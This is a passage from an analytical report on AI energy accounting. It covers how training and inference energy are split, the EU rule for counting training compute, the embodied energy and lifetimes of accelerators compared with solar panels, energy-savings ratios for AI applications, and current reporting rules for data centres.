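Training and answering use equal amounts of energy when N = T / e, where T is the training energy, N is the number of answers and e is the energy per answer. If T is 480 million kWh, that takes about 1.4 trillion short answers at 0.34 Wh each, or 3.2 billion agent tasks at 150 Wh each. For a much smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, Morrison and colleagues calculated 1 to 21 billion answers. The higher number applies with batching, which lowers the energy per answer, so more answers are needed to match the training energy.

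*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* applies the same division to emissions. In its example, a company spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model for internal tools and a customer chatbot. Training accounts for 32–56% of the resulting emissions. Part of that range comes from how the calculation treats contracts for clean electricity. These contracts lower the emissions attributed to inference without changing its energy use, so training's share rises.

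The calculation assumes that training emitted 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens over its life. The next table varies the number of tokens. Its last column uses about 160,000 tonnes instead of 10,000, which is the 480 million kWh for Grok 4 multiplied by average US grid emissions per kWh.

| Tokens over the model's life | Training share, 10,000 tonnes | Training share, 160,000 tonnes |
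|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 83% | 99% |
| 100 trillion | 32% | 89% |
| 1,000 trillion | 5% | 44% |

The 10,000 tonnes come from Meta's figure for Llama 3.3, which is much smaller than the largest commercial models, so the example may understate training emissions. But 100 trillion tokens is probably too few for a popular model. About 31,000 people using a coding agent as heavily as Zeke Hausfather did would reach that number in eight weeks, although most of those tokens would be stored context. No developer of a frontier model discloses how many tokens it processes over its lifetime, so outsiders cannot tell which row applies.

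Any figure for training energy per token published while a model is still in service depends on a forecast of how long the model will last. If the developer retires it early, the actual figure will be higher than the published one. A model that the developer never releases has no output, so its training energy has to be counted in a general total or assigned to other models. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting training separately until analysts agree on a rule.

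Training energy is also hard to allocate when models share a base. The 32-billion-weight reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Olmo 3 share 1.5 million kWh of earlier training. Splitting that equally gives about 860,000 kWh for the reasoning version and 760,000 kWh for the other. These totals differ by only 12%, even though the reasoning version's separate post-training used 17 times as much energy.

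In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, which raises the question of whether part of the larger model's training energy should count toward the smaller one. The same white paper proposes counting the energy used to generate those outputs but attributing the larger model's training energy only to the larger model. It compares this to recycled aluminium, where analysts count the energy for reprocessing but not for the original smelting.

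### The European Commission's rule for counting compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working boundary for what counts as training, measured in FLOP. Companies need it because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not legally binding.

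The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models below the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the weights.

| Computation | Counted towards the systemic-risk threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the new model starts from | Yes |
| Synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
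| Synthetic data that is public | No |
| Evaluations that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Training of the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. A failed experiment in generating data does not count if the developer discards the results. The guidelines do not list failed training runs separately, but the same reasoning would exclude a run whose weights the developer discards. Practice answers in reinforcement learning seem to count, since the developer generates them to train the model.

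This boundary would include at most about 4.0 million of the 12.3 million kWh used for Olmo 3, covering the final runs and synthetic data. If the synthetic data were public, it would include only the 1.95 million kWh for the final runs. Publishing the data would thus cut the counted total by about half without saving any energy. The Commission makes the exception because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data.

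The rule suits its purpose, because a failed experiment does not make the released model more capable. Applied to energy, however, it would leave out most of the energy used in development. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. By Denain and Wu's figures, a chip can do about 1.5 times as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so two models with the same counted compute may have used different amounts of energy. The guidelines allow a 30% error in the estimate, but including experiments would change the energy total by far more.

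### When agents do the research

AI agents now do part of the research behind new models. They write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. Running these agents is inference, but they are used for development, so a company could report the electricity under either heading.

Suppose a company uses 100 million kWh a year to run a model, including 20 million for its own research agents. Classifying this energy by activity counts all 100 million as inference, while classifying it by purpose counts 80 million as inference and adds the other 20 million to development. The company's total is the same either way, but the choice changes the reported energy per customer answer and training energy of the next model. An analyst who combines figures from two companies with different rules could count the 20 million twice or miss it.

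Reinforcement learning already combines training a model with running it. Morrison and colleagues describe generating practice answers as functionally identical to running a model for users at large scale. This step took 87% of the energy for the larger reasoning model's separate post-training. Morrison and colleagues also expect automated research to increase the energy spent on experiments.

The Commission's rule excludes computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training technique. It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies if an agent runs the experiments and then rewrites the training code itself.

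## How much do manufacturing and hardware lifetime change the totals?

Published energy figures for AI answers and training runs usually leave out the energy used to make the chips. Manufacturing accounts for almost all the energy that goes into a solar panel, so a panel's EROI rises nearly in proportion to its lifetime. An accelerator uses much more energy running than it took to make, so a longer life changes the total energy per answer or training run by only a few percent. Lifetime matters more for carbon emissions, especially when a data centre runs on clean electricity.

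### Solar panels that last 17, 25 or 30 years

Raugei and colleagues start from an output of 120 kWh per square metre a year for a Swiss solar panel, falling by 0.5% annually. Manufacture and faulty equipment take up to 310 kWh. In the table, only the lifetime varies.

| Lifetime | Electricity delivered per square metre | Net energy gain | EROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 1,960 kWh | 1,650 kWh | 6.3 |
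| 25 years | 2,827 kWh | 2,517 kWh | 9.1 |
| 30 years | 3,351 kWh | 3,041 kWh | 10.8 |

Cutting the panel's life by 32%, from 25 years to 17, lowers its EROI by 31%, but the panel is still clearly an energy source. With Ferroni and Hopkirk's figures for output, manufacture and faulty equipment, the same cut would lower the EROI from 1.6 to about 1.1, even without counting storage or wages.

Ferroni and Hopkirk derived their 17-year panel lifetime from the weight of old panels that German recyclers had processed. Raugei and colleagues object that those panels date from 1980 to 1998, when solar power was essentially a pilot programme, and that owners had incentives to replace working panels with more efficient ones. They call this replacement a one-time effort that has ended in Germany.

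Their evidence for longer lives is suggestive but limited. Part of it comes from a single solar plant, the first in Switzerland to be connected to the grid, built in 1982. It lost only 0.2% of its output a year over two decades, and all its panels still worked. They also note that Switzerland reported no retired panels in 2015. But the country's solar capacity had grown from 125 to 1,394 megawatts in the previous five years, so about nine-tenths of it was too new to have worn out. The 25-year life comes from manufacturers' warranties. For a panel sold in 2016, all three lifetimes in the table are forecasts.

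Replacing a panel early can still produce a net energy gain. The average Swiss panel in use in 2005 produced about 88 kWh per square metre a year. At the same rate of ageing, its output would fall to about 81 kWh after 17 years. Replacing it with a 120 kWh panel would then add 39 kWh a year, so the new panel would take about 8 years to return the 310 kWh invested in it, compared with 2.6 years on an empty roof. An owner with space for both would gain more energy by keeping the old panel and adding the new one.

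### Embodied energy of an accelerator

For an accelerator, the equivalent calculation spreads the embodied energy over the hours in which the chip does useful work:

Energy per useful hour = embodied energy / (lifetime in hours × utilisation) + electricity per useful hour

Utilisation here means the share of its life that a chip spends working on tasks, not the fraction of its peak speed.

Few studies publish the embodied energy of an AI chip. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, provide enough data to estimate it for Nvidia's A100, a GPU released in 2020. They took a card apart, dissolved some of its chip packages in acid to measure the silicon inside, and analysed the metals in its parts. They assumed that a card runs continuously for three years at 400 watts, and so uses about 10,500 kWh.

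Running the card accounted for 98.5% of its lifetime use of fossil fuels and uranium on the French grid and 96.2% on the grid in Iowa. The remainder, which went into making, shipping and disposing of the card, equals the fuel needed to generate about 160 kWh in France or 415 kWh in Iowa. The French figure is lower because a kWh from France's mostly nuclear grid takes more fossil fuel and uranium than one from Iowa's.

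The next table uses both figures, plus an invented high case of 3,000 kWh for a machine that draws one kilowatt. Per kilowatt, the high case is almost three times the Iowa figure, which allows for the host computer and other equipment that Falk and colleagues did not count.

| Case | Embodied energy | Embodied share, 2-year life | 4-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 card, French grid | 160 kWh | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
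| A100 card, Iowa grid | 415 kWh | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Invented high case | 3,000 kWh | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Shortening the hardware's life from six years to two raises total energy per year by 1.5% for the card in France, 4% in Iowa and 11% in the invented case. For comparison, counting the equipment around Google's accelerators raised the estimated energy of a Gemini prompt by about 70%.

Utilisation has a larger effect than lifetime because an idle chip still draws power. Falk and colleagues put the A100's idle power at 85 watts. If the card in Iowa is used only half the time, its energy per useful hour rises by 24%, mostly from electricity used while it is idle. Halving its lifetime instead raises energy per useful hour by 4%. An operator can't always improve both utilisation and lifetime, since running chips hot for long periods wears them out faster.

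### Why the embodied share depends on the electricity

Most studies report embodied impacts in carbon dioxide equivalent instead of energy. Companies already have to account for carbon, and established standards exist for calculating a product's footprint. Chip factories also release fluorinated gases, which warm the climate but don't count as energy use. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* reports that the company collected energy use data from important suppliers, but the summary gives only the resulting carbon emissions.

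In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, the most detailed of these assessments, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), all at Google, studied five of the company's TPU models. They modelled manufacturing from chip designs and supplier data, and measured machines' power use across Google's data centres every five minutes. Their boundary includes the host computer, cooling and a share of the building, but excludes racks, network equipment and separate storage. They assumed the hardware lasts six years.

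Embodied emissions over a six-year lifetime range from 386 kg per chip for the TPU v4i of 2020 to 1,101 kg for the TPU v5p of 2023. They account for 9 to 11% of life-cycle emissions if electricity is counted at the average emissions of the local grids. Counting Google's clean power contracts raises the share to between 20 and 26%.

The table shows this effect for one chip, the TPU v6e. The chip uses about 15,700 kWh over six years in every row. The three-year column halves the electricity and the share of the building but keeps the emissions from making and shipping the hardware the same.

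| Basis for electricity emissions | Emissions per kWh | Embodied share, 3-year life | Embodied share, 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of local grids | 366 g | 18% | 11% |
| Clean power matched hour by hour | 212 g | 28% | 17% |
| Clean power matched over a year | 135 g | 37% | 24% |
| Hypothetical 90% clean power | about 31 g | 71% | 58% |

Manufacturing emissions are the same in every row, so the embodied share rises down the table only because each kWh causes fewer emissions. Halving the chip's life raises its average yearly emissions by 9% in the first row and by almost 50% in the last, so lifetime matters more for carbon as a company's electricity gets cleaner.

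The table also shows why the embodied share of a chip's carbon cannot be used as the embodied share of its energy. Schneider and colleagues cite a report from TSMC, a large chipmaker, in which purchased energy causes about half of the company's emissions. If purchased energy also caused half of the v6e's 692 kg of embodied emissions, and the factories' electricity emitted 0.5 kg per kWh, manufacturing would have used about 690 kWh of electricity. That is 4% of the chip's total over six years, compared with 11% of its carbon on average grids. The estimate ignores fuel that factories burn directly and relies on an assumed 0.5 kg per kWh, but it is in the same range as the A100's.

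A company's annual emissions report can give yet another figure for the hardware's share, because the usual corporate standard counts all the emissions from making a machine in the year the company buys it. If Google bought a v6e in January, making and shipping the hardware would account for about 38% of the v6e's emissions in the first year's report, but about 9% over six years of use. These percentages use average grid emissions and leave out the building. Counting manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase makes a fast-growing company's embodied emissions look high, much as rapid growth can make a solar industry's EROI look low.

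### Footprints of a chip, a server and a cluster

NVIDIA's figure for the H100, the successor to the A100, is 1,312 kg for a board with eight GPUs, or 164 kg each. The consultancy WSP calculated it and a third party reviewed it. Memory accounts for 42% of the total, more than the processors. The boundary ends at the factory gate, so the figure excludes use and disposal.

Other estimates for single cards are similar. Falk and colleagues put the A100 at 141 kg, including shipping and disposal. *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French environment agency, found 60 to 150 kg for eight types of card. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) calculated 225 kg for the H100, 37% more than NVIDIA's figure. It attributes 176 kg to memory, compared with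 68 kg in NVIDIA's account. Its model keeps the density of memory chips constant, although density has probably increased, so the memory figure may be too high. The processor figure may be too low, because the model relies on data from an older manufacturing process.

The results diverge much more when researchers include the equipment around the GPU. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers the H100 section of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, and uses NVIDIA's figure of 164 kg per GPU. It adds 1,400 kg for each host computer, which serves four GPUs, and also counts storage, power supply and cooling. *Green500* (2026) covers Kuma, a cluster of 80 H100 servers, including its network, storage and spare parts but not the building or cooling.

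The table shows embodied carbon per GPU-hour, calculated by dividing each footprint by the hours in the assumed life. All rows assume continuous use. NVIDIA gives no lifetime with its footprint, so the first row assumes six years.

| What the estimate counts | Embodied carbon per GPU | Assumed life | Embodied carbon per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU board, NVIDIA | 164 kg | 6 years | 3.1 g |
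| GPUs and hosts, Jean Zay | 514 kg | 10 years | 5.9 g |
| The same with storage, power and cooling, Jean Zay | 1,490 kg | 9 to 25 years, by type of equipment | 13.8 g |
| Servers, network, storage and spares, Kuma | 1,210 kg | 6 years | 23.0 g |

The footprint per GPU varies by a factor of nine, mostly because the boundaries differ. Lifetime has a smaller effect. If the GPUs and hosts at Jean Zay lasted six years instead of ten, their figure would rise from 5.9 to 9.8 g. Kuma's 23 g equals about 5% of electricity emissions on a carbon-intensive grid and 58% on a very clean one.

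Two estimates for BLOOM, an open language model trained in France in 2022, show how much the assumed hardware life can affect the result. In an earlier study, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues assumed embodied emissions of 150 kg per GPU, a six-year life and 85% utilisation, and calculated 3.6 tonnes for the training run. According to Schneider and colleagues, the 150 kg was a placeholder described as "arbitrary" in its original source, but it was close to the result of the later teardown. Falk and colleagues used 141 kg but obtained 5.8 tonnes for the same run, because they assumed that the GPUs would last only three years.

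Both studies put the embodied share of BLOOM's training emissions at 13%, but by coincidence. Falk and colleagues assumed a shorter hardware life, which raised the embodied emissions. They also assumed that French electricity emits 90 g per kWh instead of 57 g, which raised the emissions from electricity by about the same proportion.

Mistral's life-cycle analysis of 2025, which Bahi lists as an externally reviewed company study, does not supply the missing energy figure for manufacturing.

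Newer chips have more embodied carbon but do more work. NVIDIA reports embodied carbon of 2,274 kg for a board with eight B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. That is 284 kg per GPU, 73% more than for an H100. But the B200 is 2.3 times as fast, so embodied carbon per 10¹⁸ operations falls from 0.66 to 0.50 g, according to NVIDIA.

These last two figures rest on the very favourable assumption that each board runs at its theoretical peak without pause for four years. Dividing each board's footprint by the number of operations it would perform at its advertised speed over that time gives the same figures. Google's equivalent for the v6e is 38 g, because Schneider and colleagues counted the operations that chips in service actually performed, at an average of about a tenth of peak speed. They also included the host and the building.

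### How long accelerators stay in use

Assumed lifetimes for AI hardware range from one year to ten. GreenIT (2025), a French organisation that studies the impact of computing, assumes that AI servers last one to three years and conventional ones seven. Falk and colleagues chose three years based on data on computing clusters and also tested values from one to four. Google assumes six, Kuma's operators have committed to six, and the Jean Zay study uses ten. These figures are assumptions and plans, so they don't show when operators actually retire their chips.

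Schneider and colleagues measured the power use of Google machines around October 2024, including two TPU models that Google first deployed in 2020. Some accelerators therefore remain useful for about four years, which makes a lifespan of one to three years for all accelerators implausible. But the measurements cover only machines still in service and don't show how many of the same age Google had already removed.

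A short sales period does not mean that a chip has a short working life. According to Morand and colleagues, the H100 and a closely related chip replaced the A100 as Nvidia's main AI product in 2023, and newer chips began to replace them at the end of 2024. But a company that stops buying a chip may still run the ones it has, perhaps by moving them from training to inference.

Uncertainty about hardware lifetime hardly matters for energy. Even if an A100 in Iowa lasted only one year, its embodied energy would be about 11% of the total. Lifetime matters much more for toxic pollution and the use of scarce metals, which come largely from manufacturing. In Falk and colleagues' study, reducing the hardware's lifetime from three years to one roughly tripled the cancer-related toxicity attributed to training a model.

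### When a more efficient chip repays its manufacture

An operator can save energy by retiring a working accelerator early if the replacement is efficient enough. The calculation resembles the one for replacing an old solar panel:

Replacement payback time = embodied energy of the new chip / energy saved per year on the same work

The energy already spent on the old chip does not enter the formula, because keeping the chip would not recover it. The same formula works for carbon. Google's data allow an estimate for replacing the TPU v5e with the v6e:

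1. A v6e performs about 3,050 × 10¹⁸ operations a year and uses 0.86 kWh for each 10¹⁸, or about 2,620 kWh.
2. For the same work, v5e chips use 2.16 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations, or about 6,590 kWh.
3. The replacement therefore saves about 3,960 kWh a year. On average grids, that avoids 1,450 kg of emissions.
4. Making and shipping the v6e and its share of the host emits 583 kg, which the savings offset in about five months.

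The next table repeats this with cleaner electricity and for another pair of chips. The energy column uses the earlier rough conversion of one kWh per kilogram of embodied carbon.

| | v5e to v6e | v4 to v5p |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year | 3,960 kWh | 890 kWh |
| Energy payback | about 2 months | about 1 year |
| Carbon payback, average grids | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| Carbon payback, clean power matched over a year | 1.1 years | 7.3 years |
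| Carbon payback, 90% clean power | 4.7 years | 32 years |

Replacing a v5e offsets the new chip's manufacturing footprint within six years in every case. Replacing a v4 with a v5p saves energy but may never save enough carbon to offset the emissions from manufacturing, because the v5p uses only 15% less energy per operation and has a much larger manufacturing footprint. Offsetting those emissions takes longer with clean electricity because each kWh saved avoids fewer emissions. Google may have had other reasons to build the v5p, such as its speed and larger memory.

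The result also depends on the workload being compared. NVIDIA advertises the B200 as up to 15 times as energy-efficient as the H100 for inference. At that ratio, a B200 running at one kilowatt on electricity that emits 366 g per kWh would offset its 284 kg of manufacturing emissions in little more than two days. For ordinary 16-bit calculations, its speed and power rating imply that it is only about 1.6 times as efficient, and offsetting those emissions would take about 53 days. Both calculations leave out the host.

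These payback times assume that the operator switches off the old chips and does no more work than before. If it keeps them running, or uses the new chips to do more, some or all of the saving disappears. Recent sales growth makes that likely. Morand and colleagues report that Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from about 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024, far more than operators would have needed to replace the cards they already had.

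## Can AI be given an energy return of its own?

An AI model delivers no energy, but some AI systems reduce the energy that other machines use. If analysts count those savings as a return, AI gets a ratio much like EROI, with a break-even point of 1:

Savings ratio = energy saved through AI / energy used by AI

An operator can meter the energy that AI uses. The energy that AI saves is harder to establish, because it is the difference between what people used and an estimate of what they would have used without AI.

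### How a boundary can turn a gain into a loss

The European standards body ETSI (2026) uses a smart fridge as an example in its final draft standard for assessing AI's environmental impact. The fridge has a basic mode and an enhanced mode, in which AI adjusts the cooling to the contents. ETSI gives no energy figures, so the ones below are invented.

| What the account includes | Saved per year | Used per year | Savings ratio |
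|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for cooling and for running the AI | 20 kWh | 8 kWh | 2.5 |
| The same, plus extra electronics and a share of training | 20 kWh | 13 kWh | 1.5 |
| The same, minus 10 kWh for extra food that owners now keep cold | 10 kWh | 13 kWh | 0.8 |

The fridge and its AI are the same in every row, but the widest boundary turns a net saving into a net loss. The last row subtracts rebound, which is extra use that occurs because something has become cheaper or easier. The share of the savings that rebound can cancel before the gain disappears is

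Break-even rebound = 1 − 1 / savings ratio

At a ratio of 2.5, AI still saves energy overall unless rebound cancels more than 60% of the savings. At 1.5, the limit is about a third.

Researchers can measure such a ratio reliably when the savings occur within AI development. *The Power of Training* (2024) compared training a complete model for every new task with training one part of it in advance and reusing that part. On average, the advance training saved as much energy as it had used after 7 to 13 reuses. Dividing twenty reuses by those figures, as one divides a solar panel's lifetime by its energy payback time, would give a savings ratio of 1.5 to 2.9. The baseline is reliable because the researchers could run both versions, whereas a building's owner cannot go through the same winter both with and without AI.

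### The baseline without AI

Suppose a building's heating takes 100,000 kWh a year with a fixed timer, 88,000 with a good conventional controller and 85,000 with an AI system that uses another 4,000. Compared with the timer, the AI system saves 15,000 kWh of heating and has a savings ratio of 3.8. Compared with the conventional controller, it saves 3,000 kWh and has a ratio of 0.75. If the owner would have bought the conventional controller anyway, the second ratio is the right one.

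The same problem arises when the return is work instead of energy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) measures what AI systems produce in dollars and working hours per unit of energy. An AI system used 0.43 MJ (about 0.12 kWh) and saved an average of 0.78 hours compared with experts working alone, but 0.58 hours compared with experts who already used AI. Under stricter requirements for success across four runs, the net dollar value per joule became negative compared with the experts who used AI. Buyers can use hours per joule to choose between systems, but not to find an energy break-even point.

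A baseline can also change during the period an assessment covers. AIOTI's *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), from an industry alliance for connected devices, examines sensors that monitor the bolts on wind turbines. The sensors could reduce how long turbines are stopped for inspections, which would let them generate more electricity. AIOTI estimates the emissions avoided over 25 years by comparing this extra electricity with France's average supply, which will probably become cleaner. As it does, each extra kWh will avoid less carbon, even if the sensors work equally well.

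### Which applications get the credit

Much of the AI that saves energy is different from the AI that drives the growth of data centres. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) reports that many commercial energy tools still use older machine-learning methods. Models specialised for energy or science typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

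Dividing the energy a heating controller saves by the energy it uses may give an enormous ratio, while dividing the same savings by the energy use of all AI models would give a much smaller one. The first ratio is useful to someone buying a controller, but it is not evidence that a chatbot saves energy.

A complete separation would understate the contribution of frontier models, because techniques spread from one kind of AI to the other. Spencer and Singh note that transformers, the design behind most chatbots, have improved predictions of how new materials will behave. Researchers and grid operators also use language models. But there is no obvious way to decide how much of the energy saved by a better battery should be credited to the model that helped find its material.

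Some useful AI applications save no energy. In eight European countries, AI manages heating, ventilation and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings, which has made 2 gigawatts of demand response available, or about 8 kilowatts per building. Demand response lowers consumption when the grid is under strain. A building that heats its rooms an hour early to avoid that period may use just as much energy over the day. The service can still help prevent a blackout, but it adds to the numerator of the savings ratio only if total consumption falls.

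### The IEA's estimates for 2035

Spencer and Singh estimate that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) of energy in 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and households adopted them widely. They project that data centres will use 700 to 1,700 billion kWh that year, or about 2.5 to 6.1 EJ. They also estimate that AI could raise economic output by 1.3 to 3.8%, which would add 6 to 19 EJ to energy demand.

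The table combines these figures under different boundaries. It pairs low data-centre use with low economic growth and high use with high growth.

| What the ratio includes | Low AI growth | High AI growth |
|---|---|---|
| All potential savings, divided by data-centre electricity | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Half the potential savings | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| All potential savings, with electricity converted to primary energy | 2.1 | 0.9 |
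| All potential savings, minus extra demand from economic growth | 3.0 | −0.9 |

AI saves far more energy than data centres use under the narrow boundary in the first row. With the wide boundary in the last row, the result ranges from a net saving of about 5 EJ to a net increase in demand of about 12 EJ. The result also depends on the units. The third row assumes that power plants turn 40% of primary energy into electricity and that all the savings are in fuel. Some would be in electricity, so its estimate is too pessimistic.

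None of these ratios is a forecast. They understate AI's return by including data centres' non-AI work in the denominator, but overstate it by assuming very high adoption in the numerator. Most successes so far are individual projects, and energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the main barrier. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which supply data that such systems need.

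Whether to subtract the energy demand that economic growth creates is also debatable. People who earn more because of AI may travel more or buy larger homes, which takes energy, but they also get something they want. There is a similar dispute over whether to count the energy used when solar installers spend their wages. A government forecasting total demand has to include this consumption, but an engineer comparing two heating controllers can ignore it.

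Spencer and Singh decline to combine the three estimates into a net figure because the estimates differ too much in scope and certainty. They have the most confidence in data-centre demand, which they calculate from equipment shipments and construction projects. They extrapolate the savings from case studies, and these savings could shrink if cheaper energy services lead people to use more of them. The effect of economic growth depends on how quickly AI spreads and on what people do with higher incomes.

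The IEA's previous report, from 2025, estimated that broad use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by an amount equivalent to about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, according to Axios (2025) in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*. Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of that report, gives assumed fuel savings of 2 to 10% for AI-assisted driving and 10 to 20% for autonomous trucks. It also gives the effect of widespread adoption, a cut of more than 1.5 EJ, or about 4%, in road freight energy use.

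Data centres emit about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from electricity use, and could emit 500 million in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly, according to an article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia. The analysts conclude that fears of AI greatly worsening climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it. The IEA's newest central projection for data centre emissions in 2035 is lower, at about 350 million tonnes.

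### Criticism of companies' claims

*The AI climate hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined claims by technology companies and institutions including the IEA that AI benefits the climate, and found the evidence generally weak and the potential benefits overstated. *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, a summary by CAAD, one of the campaign groups that supported the work, reports that only 26% of the 154 claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence.

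CAAD calls 74% of the claims "unproven" because they cited no academic paper. But a company can measure a real saving in its own factory without publishing a paper, and a published paper can use a poor baseline. The figures are better evidence that outsiders cannot check most claims than that the claims are false.

More important for the savings ratio, Joshi's review also found no case in which a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. Most of the claimed benefits came from what AlgorithmWatch's account of the findings calls "traditional" AI. Spencer and Singh are much more optimistic about the savings, but they similarly distinguish the systems that optimise energy use from the models that consume most of the electricity. A company that subtracts the optimising systems' savings from the models' consumption could make a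 fast-growing chatbot business appear to save energy.

### The international method for avoided emissions

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a standard method for such claims, Recommendation L.1480. The revised version, *Enabling the Net Zero transition*, approved in July 2025, applies to digital technology in general and covers both a single customer's use and a company's claims about all its customers.

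The method divides the effects of a digital product into three groups:

- First-order effects are the emissions from making, running and disposing of the product itself.
- Second-order effects are changes caused by using it, such as less fuel burned by a heating system.
- Higher-order effects are wider changes in behaviour, including rebound.

Orange's *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts including the rebound effect* gives remote work as an example. The video system always adds emissions, and less commuting reduces them. Some employees may also move house, which can change how far they travel. The net result is the sum of these effects, with reductions counted as negative numbers.

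L.1480 allows three levels of assessment:

| Level | Savings after subtracting the product's own footprint | Higher-order effects |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Must assess | Must assess, in numbers if these are robust, otherwise in words |
| Tier 2 | Must assess | Must identify, without estimating their size |
| Tier 3 | Must consider | Should identify |

At every level, the assessor sets a functional unit, defines a scenario without the product and maps the consequences of using it. The assessor then collects data, tests how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, reports it and submits it to critical review.

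For AI, ETSI's draft also requires the baseline to be credible and up to date. If the baseline describes past practice, the assessor must have observed what the user did before adopting AI. Assessors must justify their choice of observations and show that they did not cherry-pick. Because AI may change whole organisations, ETSI wants them to monitor higher-order effects over time.

These rules would exclude many weak claims, but L.1480 still lets a company choose an undemanding assessment. AIOTI used the method's Tier 3, which the ITU describes as "not considered rigorous", to assess the wind-turbine sensors and two versions of an automated factory inspection system. The factory assessments include estimated emissions from workers' travel, bodily energy use and waste, which may continue after a camera replaces an inspector, depending on what the inspector does next.

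L.1480 also measures greenhouse gases rather than energy. The emissions avoided per kWh depend on the grid, so an avoided-emissions figure cannot be used as the numerator of an energy ratio without the underlying energy data.

### Net-benefit assessments in the US bill

In June 2026, Senator Edward Markey and four colleagues introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (S. 4727) in the U.S. Senate. Alongside its reporting rules for data centres, the bill would require federal agencies to recommend environmental uses of AI to Congress "based on net-benefit assessments", but it does not define a net benefit.

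The agencies would first have to decide which benefit to measure. The bill covers energy, water, air pollution and electronic waste, among other impacts, and an AI system may reduce one while increasing another. If a system saves electricity in Norway but uses scarce water in Arizona, its net benefit depends on how much weight the agencies give each.

They would also need a common baseline, a rule for allocating the energy used to train general-purpose models, a period to cover and a decision on how to treat rebound. L.1480 would help with the baseline and rebound, at least for emissions. Without such rules, two agencies could recommend opposite uses of AI, much as two studies in the 1970s gave ERDA opposite rankings of oil shale and geothermal power.

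### Whether an energy report should include benefits

The case for counting benefits is that a report of energy use alone can mislead. A factory that installs an AI controller may report more computing energy even though its total energy use falls. If customers or regulators judge AI only by its consumption, they may discourage applications that would save far more energy than they use. Kim and colleagues note a related criticism, that carbon footprint studies miss wider effects by looking only at a model's training or use. Those effects include harms, so a company that counts the fuel its AI saves in trucks would also have to count any extra oil its AI helps a customer extract.

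The practical reasons to keep benefits out of the energy total are stronger. Data-centre operators can meter their own electricity use but usually cannot observe their customers' savings. Several companies can also claim the same saving. If a building saves 100,000 kWh, the chipmaker, the cloud provider, the model developer and the software seller could each report the full amount, for a total of 400,000 kWh. The grid must also supply a data centre's full demand even if the same company's software saves electricity in another country.

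The IEA follows this approach in its forecasts. Its main energy scenarios include the electricity demand of data centres but exclude the potential savings from AI and the extra demand from AI-driven growth. Spencer and Singh publish estimates of both separately, with their assumptions, so readers can consider the benefits and still see how much electricity data centres need.

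## What do current and proposed rules require companies to report?

Most of these rules require data centre operators to report the whole site's energy use, for AI and for everything else. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to document the energy used to train each model, although only regulators can ask to see the figure. None of the rules in the table requires a company to report the energy used to make its accelerators.

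In early December 2026, only the AI Act and the EU's data-centre reporting were in force.

| Rule | Who reports, and on what | Energy covered | Who sees the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers, on each model | Training energy; inference as computation only | Regulators, on request | In force |
| EU data-centre reporting | Operators, on each site from 500 kW | Energy used on site | Authorities; the public sees mainly totals | In force |
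| EU data-centre label | The same operators | Ratio of site energy to computing energy | Public, for each site | Proposed |
| US survey, Form EIA-872 | Data centres from 1 MW | Energy used on site | Public totals only | Proposed |
| US Form 861, new section | Utilities, on computing sites | Details not yet settled | Not yet settled | Passed by Congress |
| US Senate bill S. 5054 | Operators, on each site from 25 MW | Monthly electricity, on-site generation, backup power | Public, for each site | Introduced |
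| US Senate bill S. 4727 | Operators, on AI sites above 50 MW | Electricity, on-site generation, carbon per task | Public, except trade secrets | Introduced |
| US Clean Cloud Act | Operators and utilities, on sites above 100 kW | Electricity, on-site generation | Federal agencies | Introduced |

### The AI Act's file on each model

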